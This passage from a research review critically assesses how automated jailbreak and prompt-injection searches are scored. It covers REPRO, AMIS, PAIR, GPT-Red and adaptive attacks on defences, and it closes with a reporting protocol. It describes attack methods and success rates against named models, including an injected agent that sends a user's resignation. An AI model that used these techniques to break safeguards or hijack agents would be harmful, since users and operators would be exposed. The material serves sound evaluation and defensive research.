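For GPT-4o-mini, the median was 24 on AdvBench but 66 on JailbreakBench. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to harder requests, but part of it may come from starting without stored attacks. The 66 appears to come from the experiment on the system's components, which had none at the start. That experiment had a median of three iterations for this target, and one batch of 24 plus two of 21 makes 66. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge in general terms that stored attacks may explain much of the early success, and that they have not measured how much.

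### Which judge was the most lenient?

To check whether Qwen was too lenient, Alotaibi and Ahmed sampled 365 replies from five targets and gave them to Qwen, GPT-4 and Mistral Small with the same rubric. They report that GPT-4 was more lenient than Qwen in 54 of their 60 disagreements, and Mistral in 23 of 32. They conclude that either judge would have raised REPRO's success rate, but their published counts, reproduced in the table below, support the opposite conclusion.

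| Judges compared | Both accept | Only the first accepts | Only the second accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPT-4 | 183 | 54 | 6 | 122 |
| Qwen, Mistral | 214 | 23 | 9 | 119 |
| GPT-4, Mistral | 178 | 11 | 45 | 131 |

Qwen was the most lenient of the three, with 237 acceptances, compared with 223 for Mistral and 189 for GPT-4.

Alotaibi and Ahmed most likely misread the two middle columns when they wrote their interpretation. The column labels can't have been swapped, because Qwen would then have accepted 189 replies in the top row and 223 in the second, although it judged the same 365 replies in both.

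The mistake affects the paper's main argument. The paper calls Qwen's apparent strictness its strongest evidence that lenient judging did not greatly inflate the result. In fact, GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 replies that Qwen accepted (23%), and Mistral rejected 23 (10%).

It would still be wrong to cut the headline rate from 100% to 77%, because the sample isn't limited to replies that ended a search, GPT-4 makes mistakes too, and a search with GPT-4 as its judge might have continued until GPT-4 accepted something. Agreement also varied by target. The three judges gave the same verdict on 97% of GPT-4o-mini's replies to AdvBench requests, but on only 61% of Grok 4.1 Fast's.

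Qwen may give different verdicts on the same reply. Alotaibi and Ahmed designed the sample so that 70% of the replies, or about 255, would be successes, apparently by Qwen's original verdicts. When Qwen judged the sample again, it accepted 237. If the sample matched the design, Qwen reversed its verdict on at least 18 replies. A search that stops at the first acceptance benefits from this inconsistency, because a borderline reply needs to pass only once.

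In another check, Alotaibi and Ahmed rescored the successful attacks on JailbreakBench and HarmBench with those benchmarks' own judging prompts, but not the judge models the benchmarks specify. Every attack passed, which would mean 2,600 successes if they rescored all of them. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that GPT-4 rejected nearly a quarter of what Qwen had accepted. Changing the judging prompt may be a much weaker test than changing the judge model.

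No human annotators rated REPRO's replies. Alotaibi and Ahmed print one reply to show that the harm is genuine. They sensibly cut it short for ethical reasons, but the printed part contains only general remarks about software bugs, so a reader can't tell whether the attack worked.

### People confirmed less than other models did

The table compares these second checks. Its last column gives the share of the first judge's successes that the second check also counted as harmful.

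| First judge | What it had accepted | Second check | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, above 0.5 | replies to five kinds of attack | auditors and paid labellers | 22% of 6,642 replies |
| StrongREJECT, above 0.8 | untrained attacker against Circuit Breakers | one blind annotator | 32% of 22 requests |
| Qwen3-8B | sample of REPRO's replies | GPT-4 | 77% of 237 replies |
| Qwen3-8B | sample of REPRO's replies | Mistral Small | 90% of 237 replies |

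The human checks confirmed a much smaller share of successes than the automatic checks did. The rows differ in attack, target and first judge, which could explain some of the gap. But shared errors between models would also produce it, because the second model would accept many of the replies that the first wrongly counted as successes. The 77% and 90% are therefore weak evidence that most of REPRO's successes are real.

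The searches do find real failures. People confirmed more than 1,400 harmful replies in the audit, and the attacker that Limbach and colleagues trained improved according to both human raters and the judge. The size of a reported success rate is much less reliable, and no single correction factor will fix it. In the earlier example, a 90% rate at 20% precision becomes 18% if each broken request has one accepted reply, and about 80% if each has ten. Rankings are uncertain too, since Best-of-N lost its lead after correction, though the trained attacker kept its lead.

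REPRO's true success rate could be close to 100% or well below it. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the most valuable next step would be for people, and a judge that the search never used, to label a sample of the requests the search counted as broken.

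## Does a template that wins the search work elsewhere?

A template can fail elsewhere even if people confirm every success it had during the search, because it may suit only the requests it was tuned on or only one target. To tell this apart from judge hacking, a tester can try the template on old and new requests and have both the in-loop judge and a held-out judge score all the replies. The table uses invented success rates to show what each problem looks like.

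| | Old requests, in-loop judge | Old requests, held-out judge | New requests, in-loop judge | New requests, held-out judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted template | 60% | 56% | 30% | 28% |
| Template that exploits the judge | 60% | 15% | 58% | 14% |

The overfitted template stops working on new requests, whichever judge scores the responses. The other template still scores high on new requests, but its score falls when a different judge is used.

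Results on a different target are harder to interpret. A template may win the search by getting the original target to write in a style that the judge overrates. If another target doesn't write that way, the in-loop score drops. This looks like poor transfer, but the template never worked on the original target either. The tester therefore also needs to score the original target's responses with the held-out judge.

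### One attack for a whole benchmark

REPRO normally runs a separate search for each request. In an extra experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed scored every candidate on all 50 AdvBench requests to find a single attack that worked on all of them. They found one for each of three target models, after 26 iterations on Qwen3-8B, 89 on GPT-4o-mini and 193 on Llama 3.1 8B. A search took up to 17 hours.

These perfect scores are training scores, as Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge. They avoid calling the attacks universal and did not try them on new requests. A long search can also reach a perfect score by luck. If REPRO carried three candidates from each round to the next, as it usually does, the run on Llama tried about 2,900 prompts. A prompt that works on 85% of requests overall has roughly a 1 in 3,400 chance of succeeding on 50 in a row. If all 2,900 prompts were that good, at least one perfect score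 would be more likely than not. Most were probably worse, so this isn't an estimate of the true rate, but 50 out of 50 is compatible with a rate well below 100%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also report a 95% confidence interval of 92.9% to 100% for each shared attack. They explain elsewhere that such intervals indicate the results a different sample of similar requests might give. That interpretation makes some sense for REPRO's ordinary results, because each new request would get its own search, but not for a shared attack, which the search fitted to these particular requests.

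The paper suggests that the search on Qwen finished quickly because Qwen is more susceptible to attacks that work across many kinds of harm. But Qwen3-8B was also the judge in that run, and it may have been easy to satisfy because it was grading its own replies.

### A second set of requests

In their re-runs, Koo and colleagues included a stricter test of reusable text. They used SeqAR, a rival of AMIS that writes characters for the target to play and combines them with any request. They trained the characters on 20 AdvBench requests, then tested them on 50 others and on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 90% on AdvBench and 89% on JailbreakBench. On GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 38% on AdvBench to 0% on JailbreakBench.

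The drop is too large to be explained by chance, and it also appeared with a different wording of the judge's question, which gave 42% and 0%. Without any jailbreak, the JailbreakBench requests succeeded 3% of the time. So the characters may have made GPT-4o-mini more likely to refuse, or something may have gone wrong in the run.

The success rate of another rival, PAP, changed in the opposite direction. PAP applies 40 persuasion techniques that people worked out in advance, so it has no search to overfit. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, it succeeded on 6% of the AdvBench requests and 67% of the JailbreakBench ones. The best JailbreakBench replies averaged only 0.16 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, so many of those successes were of little use. Changing the test set can therefore raise or lower a success rate substantially without any overfitting.

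Koo and colleagues also took the grading rubric that AMIS had tuned on each set and used it, unchanged, to guide new searches on the other. The target was Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Requests | Rubric tuned on the same set | Rubric from the other set |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (50) | 88% | 86% |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 78% | 87% |

On JailbreakBench, the imported rubric beat the native one by nine requests. Koo and colleagues suggest that AdvBench's short, direct requests give a clearer signal for tuning a rubric. The imported rubric also had a head start, because it was finished when the search began, while the native search used unfinished rubrics in its early rounds. But on AdvBench, the imported rubric had the same head start and did slightly worse than the native one.

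Chance may be the main cause. If outcomes varied independently from run to run, the difference between two such rates would have a standard error of up to 5 points, so a gap of nine would be unusual but not remarkable. Whatever its cause, the gap makes the paper's smaller differences hard to trust. For example, AMIS's outer loop added only two points on AdvBench, while replacing the tuned rubric with one from another data set can add nine.

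Koo and colleagues conclude that AMIS learns general criteria for harm instead of memorising a data set. The exchange suggests that the search works with either tuned rubric, but it isn't evidence that the attacks generalise, because the attacker wrote new prompts for every request.

### From one target to another

To test transfer between models, Koo and colleagues chose one of AMIS's prompts for each of the 50 AdvBench requests and sent it to the other targets. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

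| Prompts found on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 60% | 54% | 8% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 98% | 82% | 6% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 86% | 100% | 4% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54% | 52% | 50% | 90% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 76% | 78% | 8% | 100% |

Prompts found on GPT-4o succeeded on only 4% of requests to Haiku, while those found on Haiku succeeded on 42% to 54% of requests to the other models. Koo and colleagues conclude that prompts found on models with stronger safety training tend to generalise better.

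The table gives this explanation little support. Averaged over the other four targets, Haiku's prompts succeeded on 49.5% of requests and GPT-4o's on 51%. Even that comparison favours Haiku's prompts, because their average excludes Haiku, the hardest target. On Llama and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o's prompts did much better than Haiku's. On Sonnet 4, Haiku's prompts did best, as the explanation predicts, but they beat Llama's by only five requests.

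The prompts found on Sonnet 4 had the highest average success rate, 60%, but did no better on Haiku than those found on Llama. The Sonnet 4 row may also contain an error, because a larger table in the appendix gives exactly the same success rates on Llama, both GPT models and Haiku for prompts found on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This could be a coincidence, but one row may be a copy of the other.

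A simpler reading is that Haiku was hard to break with any prompt that hadn't been optimised against it. AMIS starts each search from ten stock openings, which on their own succeeded on 4% of requests to Haiku and 20% of those to Sonnet 4. Prompts optimised against GPT-4o did no better on Haiku than these openings. But the openings had ten tries per request, while each transferred prompt had one. A direct AMIS attack gets more than a hundred tries, so a drop from 100% to 4% reflects fewer tries as well as poor transfer.

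Gautam and colleagues also think that a hard target pushes the search past the quirks of one model family towards weaknesses that many models share. They tuned their first collection of prompts on four mid-strength models and their second on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. On Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and Phi-4-mini, three of the five models that neither search had attacked, the second collection averaged 42% and the first 36%. However, the first collection did much better on Phi-4-mini, and it led by 40% to 36% over all five models.

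The second collection had success rates of 12% and 27% on the models it was built to attack, and higher rates on those three new models. A high success rate on a new target may therefore mean only that the target is easier to attack.

### A change of attacker

Koo and colleagues tried several attacker models against Claude 3.5 Haiku, using both AMIS and a rival attack, ActorBreaker. AMIS normally uses Llama 3.1 8B as its attacker.

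| Attacker | AMIS | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8% | 4% |

With Haiku as the attacker, AMIS succeeded on only two more requests than its stock openings do alone. Koo and colleagues explain that models with strong safety training often refuse to write harmful material, which stops the search from improving. A developer who gets a low success rate from an attacker like Haiku may therefore have measured the attacker's safeguards rather than the target's. The reason Llama 3.1 70B did so much worse as the attacker than the 8B version is less clear.

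To remove this problem, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues first trained the refusals out of 22 open models, using about 1,500 harmful examples (*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, 2025). They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four attacks, including PAIR and TAP. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. HarmBench's classifier, which took no part in the searches, scored every reply afterwards.

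More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and attackers' average success rates rose almost linearly with their scores. Write $a$ for the attacker's score and $t$ for the target's, both as fractions. The capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and the success rate under the best of the attacks follows an S-shaped curve:

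$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(k\delta + b)}}.$$

The median fit across targets has $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, which predicts that an attacker as capable as its target will succeed on about 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 62% on the exam, as the strongest one in the study did, and the target scores 80%, the predicted rate drops to 9%. If the scores are reversed, it is 68%.

The curve for the Qwen2.5 family of targets also predicted success rates on closed frontier models well. Four early Llama models were far harder to break than expected from their exam scores, probably because of heavier safety training. Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median fit. They also used the curve to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. That forecast assumes that an exam score describes a human attacker well and that people won't find better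 attacks.

Each attacker in this study also judged its own prompts during the search, which could have given stronger attackers an unfair advantage. To check this, Panfilov and colleagues kept two attackers fixed in PAIR and changed only the judge. A better judge was more likely to rank a working prompt first, but it made almost no difference to whether any of the 25 prompts worked. The stronger attackers therefore seem to have written better prompts.

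This is compatible with TAP's collapse when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, because a false 10 ended the search in that experiment, whereas Panfilov and colleagues had an outside judge examine every reply. That judge also makes mistakes, so some of the low success rates against the strongest targets may not be real.

The curve also depends on the attack. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attacks worked across larger capability gaps. According to an automatic judge, AMIS and a longer run of PAIR both jailbroke Claude Sonnet 4 on nearly every request, using an attacker with only 8 billion parameters. A tester can use the capability gap to choose an attacker, but not to conclude that a target is safe from weaker attackers.

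### Results on newer models

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 30 published attacks on 20 models from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the attacks, GPT-4o-mini judged the replies on a five-point scale, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests on which each of four attacks succeeded.

| Target | GPTFuzzer (templates) | TAP | PAIR | EvoSynth (attack programs) |
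|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 23.5% | 72.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 11% | 38.5% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 8% | 13% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 51% | 49.5% | 74.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.5% | 80.5% | 93% | 100% |

The average over all attacks and models was 49%. By model, it ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

GPTFuzzer's template search had the most variable success rate of the four methods, ranging from 0% to 98% across the 20 models. PAIR, which writes new prompts for each request, never fell below 13%. It also beat TAP on 17 of the 20 models, although TAP had beaten PAIR in Mehrotra and colleagues' original comparison.

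Some of the low rates may reflect the set-up rather than the target's safeguards. For example, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on none of the requests to Llama 4 Scout, while PAIR succeeded on almost 90% on the same model. EvoSynth's 100% on 18 of the 20 models needs the same caution as REPRO's perfect score, because it depends on one automatic judge.

A newer model is not always harder to break. PAIR's success rate fell by almost half between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the success rate of Mousetrap, an attack that hides the request inside layers of logic, rose from 71% to 97.5%. Koo and colleagues found that AMIS succeeded on 82% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% of those to the later Sonnet 4.

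A developer who tests a newer model only by replaying old prompts could easily conclude that it is much safer than it is. Gautam and colleagues sent eight existing prompt collections, some of them plain harmful requests, to GPT-5.2 and to GPT-5.4, a model from 2026. None succeeded more than 1.4% of the time on either model, while their own newly evolved prompts reached 8.5% and 12%. In *OpenRT*, new PAIR searches succeeded on 38.5% of requests to GPT-5.2. These rates aren't directly comparable because the requests, judges and numbers of attempts differ.

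The data company Scale AI ran a test with the same limit in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports how six unnamed models responded to 1,849 human-written prompts about cyberattacks. According to a judge model, the leading open-weight model gave a harmful answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. No search adapted the prompts to the target, so these rates don't show how well the models would resist a search. Searches still jailbreak some 2026 models. Tan and colleagues' JSB succeeded on nearly a third of requests to Claude Haiku 5.5.

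Many of the best-known success rates no longer apply to the models that the leading companies offer. These include PAIR's and TAP's results on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, the results of the template searches by Yu and colleagues and in *Distract*, and AMIS's results on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet 4. The rates in *OpenRT* are for models from the end of 2025. Results on open models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna still apply to anyone who runs the same weights, but they are weak evidence about newer models.

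A success rate can also go out of date even if the target hasn't changed, because attackers improve. Panfilov and colleagues advise companies to retest their existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. For a target that scores 80% on the exam, their median curve predicts that replacing an attacker that scores 62% with one that scores 80% would raise the success rate from 9% to 31%.

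## How can a loop be built and reported so that its result can be trusted?

Testers can limit a judge's mistakes by giving it less to decide. If an attack is meant to make an AI agent send an email, for example, they can check the outbox instead of asking a model whether the attack worked.

### Success as an event

This approach suits prompt injection, because the attacker usually wants the agent to do something specific. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines success with two yes-or-no conditions. Let $\tau$ be the record of a run, including everything the agent read and did. Then $\Phi_{\text{adv}}(\tau)$ is 1 if the agent carried out the planted instruction, and $\Phi_{\text{user}}(\tau)$ is 1 if it completed the user's own task. AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks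 for agents, has a program that checks each condition for each task.

The second condition matters because a defence can reduce the attack success rate to zero by making the agent give up whenever it reads something suspicious. He and colleagues don't count that as a solution, because the user still wants the task done.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that earlier automated methods struggled with prompt injection because attackers can have almost any goal, and no single grader covers them all. Writing a separate check for each scenario solves this, but it takes work, and the checks can be faulty. In one AgentDojo experiment, a defence wrongly flagged the secret the attacker was supposed to steal as an attack and deleted it. No attack could then succeed on those tasks, so the researchers left them out of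 that defence's success rate.

### GPT-Red and the Atlas attacker

When OpenAI trained GPT-Red, it defined a successful attack separately for each scenario, according to its July 2026 announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness*. Each scenario also specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email. GPT-Red trained at the same time as a varied group of defender models, a method known as self-play.

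GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they can't earn them by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. This may discourage it from repeating a single tactic, as Perez and colleagues' trained question-writer did.

Some of GPT-Red's successes are easy to verify. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, and GPT-Red practised on a simulation of it before attacking the real one. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to \$0.50, to order a new item worth over \$100 and offer it for \$0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The machine's records show whether each of these happened.

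OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attacker that combined a strict definition of success with detailed feedback. This model was trained to attack the agent in the company's Atlas browser. It could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated attacks had aimed for a particular piece of output or a single unintended action. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

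Successes like that are rare and come late in a run, so a yes-or-no reward gives the attacker little to learn from. OpenAI therefore let the attacker test drafts in a simulator, which returned the target's full reasoning and actions. Such feedback can mislead the attacker and waste its effort, but unlike a judge's false 10, it can't cause a failed attack to be reported as a success.

### How much the GPT-Red results show

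OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on an internal copy of a public prompt-injection contest, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans did in 13%. These rates depend on how many attacks each side tried, so a single GPT-Red attack isn't necessarily six times as likely to work as a human one.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no sign, in its over-refusal tests, that the model had become more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

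OpenAI reports that the new model fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test scenarios were new, but the model had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might do better. The 0.05% is also a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark, the company reports one sixth as many failures as its best production model had four months earlier, which is a large improvement but a much less dramatic one than readers might infer from the 0.05%.

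### What a check cannot cover

A program can check for an event only if someone can specify the event in advance. If the program checks for a leak of one file and the agent leaks another, the agent may count as safe. Harmful text is a bigger problem for such checks. To know whether a reply helps someone make a poison, the tester would have to know whether the instructions work, and can't safely try them. With harassment or propaganda, people may also disagree about what counts as harmful.

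Some jailbreak tests can still use a check instead of a judge. For example, a tester can hide a secret in the target's instructions and search the reply for it. But this measures how well the target keeps secrets, and a target that keeps them well may still explain how to make a weapon. Most requests in HarmBench or AdvBench need a judge or a person to grade the reply.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

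*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

For attacks on agents, the researchers separated the score that guided the search from the test that counted successes. One language model rewrote earlier attempts, and another graded the attempts from 1 to 10, because a search guided only by yes-or-no outcomes would have been little better than random. AgentDojo's checks determined whether an attack had worked.

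The trained attacker had a different score for each defence. For two jailbreak defences, the score included the verdict of HarmBench's classifier, so this part of the study again had a judge in the loop. The researchers checked every attack by hand to make sure it wasn't exploiting a weakness in the scoring.

More than 500 people took part in a competition with \$20,000 in prizes. AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes gave the wrong result, so human judges ruled on appeals. Competitors have little reason to contest a win, so appeals mostly correct false rejections. The manual check catches false acceptances.

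The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the search, which could use up to 800 queries per scenario. All the targets date from 2025 or earlier.

| Target | Defence | Fixed attack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting (marks off outside text) | 0% | 47% |
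| GPT-5 Mini | Protect AI (a filter) | 0% | 81% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | built in by training | 5% | 96% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. The search suggests that Spotlighting helped this model somewhat. The search succeeded more often with Protect AI (81%) than with no defence (75%), but with about 80 test cases this difference could easily be chance. PIGuard reduced successful attacks on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

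Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because its developers have often seen them or trained on similar ones, while a real attacker can change the wording until something works. He et al. found a similar gap on the small model Qwen3-4B. Averaged over the defences, the most successful fixed attack worked in 21.7% of cases and the most successful adaptive one in 41.8%. However, they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40 of these, all vulnerable cases, because running every adaptive attack on all of them would have cost too much. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases.

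An adaptive search can miss weaknesses too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search and human attackers both attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one human succeeded on every one. This comparison favours the humans, because it pools the attempts of hundreds of people but gives the search only one run per scenario. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The humans' lead here and GPT-Red's large lead over humans may both be real, because the two comparisons used different attackers, targets and ways of counting.

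### A protocol for judge-scored searches

When a judge is unavoidable, most of the failures described earlier have a known remedy.

| Step | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Use separate requests for searching, for choosing the winner and for the final test | A template that only suits the requests it was tuned on |
| Score the final replies with a held-out judge | A template that wins by exploiting the in-loop judge |
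| Have people label a sample of accepted and rejected replies | Errors that both judges share |
| Fix the query budget and the stopping rule in advance | A search that continues until the judge makes a mistake |
| Start cold, or report cold and warm starts separately | Stored attacks that carry a false success into later searches |
| Rerun the winning prompts and the whole search | Prompts and templates that won by luck |
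| Give an interval for every rate | Rankings that depend on one or two requests |

A search starts cold when it has no attacks stored from earlier requests. REPRO's median of 24 queries partly reflects searches that began with stored attacks. Stored attacks make the search stronger, so a developer may reasonably want to use them, but should report those results separately because they depend on which requests came first.

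### Choosing and splitting the requests

Test requests should be ones that the target ought to refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks and found that some were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Answering harmless requests raises a target's attack success rate, even though those answers aren't failures.

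A random split can also leave one set easier than the other. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach and colleagues took six of the 100 JailbreakBench requests from each category for training and four for testing. Against the Circuit Breakers defence, their trained attacker still scored 72% on the test requests and 62% on the training requests. They think the test requests were slightly easier, since other attacks also did better on them. Running an unchanged attack on both sets shows how much of a difference in scores comes from the requests. Near-copies of a request should stay in the same set, or the test will be too lenient.

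### Checking the judge on each target

A judge can be equally accurate on two targets and still rank them wrongly, because its errors may be mostly false acceptances on one target, which raise the measured success rate, and mostly false rejections on the other, which lower it.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets each produce harmful replies half the time and the judge is right on 80% of each target's replies, yet the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first target's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second target, the figures are 90% and 30%. The second target looks less safe only because of the judge's errors.

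They cite a case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method, because a single overall figure would hide this problem.

Testing the judge on a few empty, garbled and off-topic replies before the search begins can reveal some faults in minutes. When Limbach and colleagues were choosing their judge, they found that Aegis counted empty replies as successes and that two versions of Llama Guard gave high harm scores to gibberish from the Circuit Breakers model.

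The threshold for success also needs to be fixed in advance, because a tester who chooses it after seeing the scores can greatly change the reported success rate. With standard PAIR against Qwen2.5 32B, Limbach and colleagues found a success rate of 95% when they counted StrongREJECT scores above 0.5 as successes, and 40% when they counted only scores above 0.8.

### Equal budgets and a plain baseline

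Success rates from searches with different budgets measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the gradient-based attack of Zou and colleagues. The new method had 392 replies per request to choose from, while the older one had only one. If each reply to a request had an independent 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time.

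They also tested repetition alone by sending the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of its replies turned up. At least one try succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reached 88%. The judges weren't identical, and the harmless requests in the set probably raised both rates. Still, a report on a new search should show how often the plain request succeeds with the same number of tries.

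Similarly, Limbach and colleagues found that the standard version of PAIR, with 30 streams of three steps, succeeded on 40% of their training requests to Qwen2.5 32B. A version that made 512 attempts in a single step, so that the attacker never saw the results of earlier attempts, succeeded on 68%. In this case, making more attempts helped more than learning from a few. Without the second version, a reader might have credited a rival method's lead over PAIR to its design, when much of that lead came from a larger budget.

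A tester who has logged more attempts than the budget allows can estimate the success rate at a smaller budget without running the attack again. If the judge accepted $k$ of $m$ attempts at a request, the chance that a random selection of $n$ attempts contains at least one accepted reply is

$$1 - \binom{m-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{m}{n}.$$

If 5 of 50 attempts produced accepted replies, a run of 10 attempts would have succeeded about 69% of the time. This estimate is valid for repeated sampling or a fixed set of prompts, but not for a search that learns as it goes, because later attempts depend on earlier ones.

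### Repeats and intervals

It is worth repeating both each prompt, to measure how reliably it works, and the whole search, to see how much the result depends on a lucky start. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that its search varied a lot from run to run and says that several independent runs would probably find more successes.

A confidence interval shows how much a rate could vary by chance. If a search succeeds on 40 of 50 requests, the rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. The sample size is 50 even if the search made 1,200 attempts, because attempts at the same request aren't independent. When the rate is small, the interval is wide relative to it. An attack that succeeds in 3 of 40 cases has a rate of 7.5% and an interval of about 3% to 20%.

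To compare two attacks on the same requests, a tester should count the requests that each attack broke and the other didn't. Suppose attack A broke eight requests that B didn't, and B broke four that A didn't. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time, so the four-request lead is weak evidence that A is better.

These intervals account only for random variation. A larger test set narrows them but doesn't remove the judge's bias, so a precise result can still be wrong.

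### Labelling accepted and rejected replies

Labels on accepted replies show how many of them the judge should have rejected. Both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and the study by Limbach and colleagues labeled only accepted replies. Without labels on rejected replies, a tester can't tell how many harmful replies the judge missed.

Suppose a search produces 1,200 replies and the judge accepts 100. People read all 100 and find 31 harmful ones. They also read a random 100 of the 1,100 rejected replies and find one harmful one. The judge therefore missed an estimated 11 harmful replies, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 60. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by reading more of the replies that the judge nearly accepted, where mistakes are probably more common, and fewer of the obvious refusals. The estimate must then weight each group by its total number of replies.

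The labellers shouldn't know which attack or target produced a reply, or how the judge scored it.

### Correcting the success rate for judge precision

In that example, judge precision is 31%. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that a request with $K$ accepted replies was really broken is $1 - (1-p)^K$, the formula given earlier, where $p$ is the precision. With $p = 0.31$, the chance is 31% for one accepted reply and $1 - 0.69^5$, or about 84%, for five. To correct an overall success rate, the tester calculates this chance for each request, counting requests with no accepted replies as zero, and averages the results.

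The judge's errors often aren't independent. A target may answer the same request in much the same way each time, and a judge that mistakes one of these answers for a harmful one will probably mistake the others too. A search strengthens this correlation by making small changes to prompts the judge has already accepted. The table shows how much assuming independence matters when precision is 31%.

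| Accepted replies for the request | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 84% | 55% | 31% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 70% | 31% |

The middle column assumes that precision varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a common model for proportions. In the last column, the accepted replies to a request are either all harmful or all harmless, so collecting more than one per request adds no information.

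Limbach and colleagues point out that uncertainty in the estimate of $p$ makes the corrected rate slightly too low on average. With 100 labels and five accepted replies per request, this bias is less than one percentage point. Correlated errors are a much bigger concern, since a correlation of 0.5 makes the corrected rate about 30 points too high. Chance variation in the labels also matters. Finding 31 harmful replies out of 100 is compatible with a precision from 23% to 41%, so even with independent errors, the corrected rate of 84% could be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

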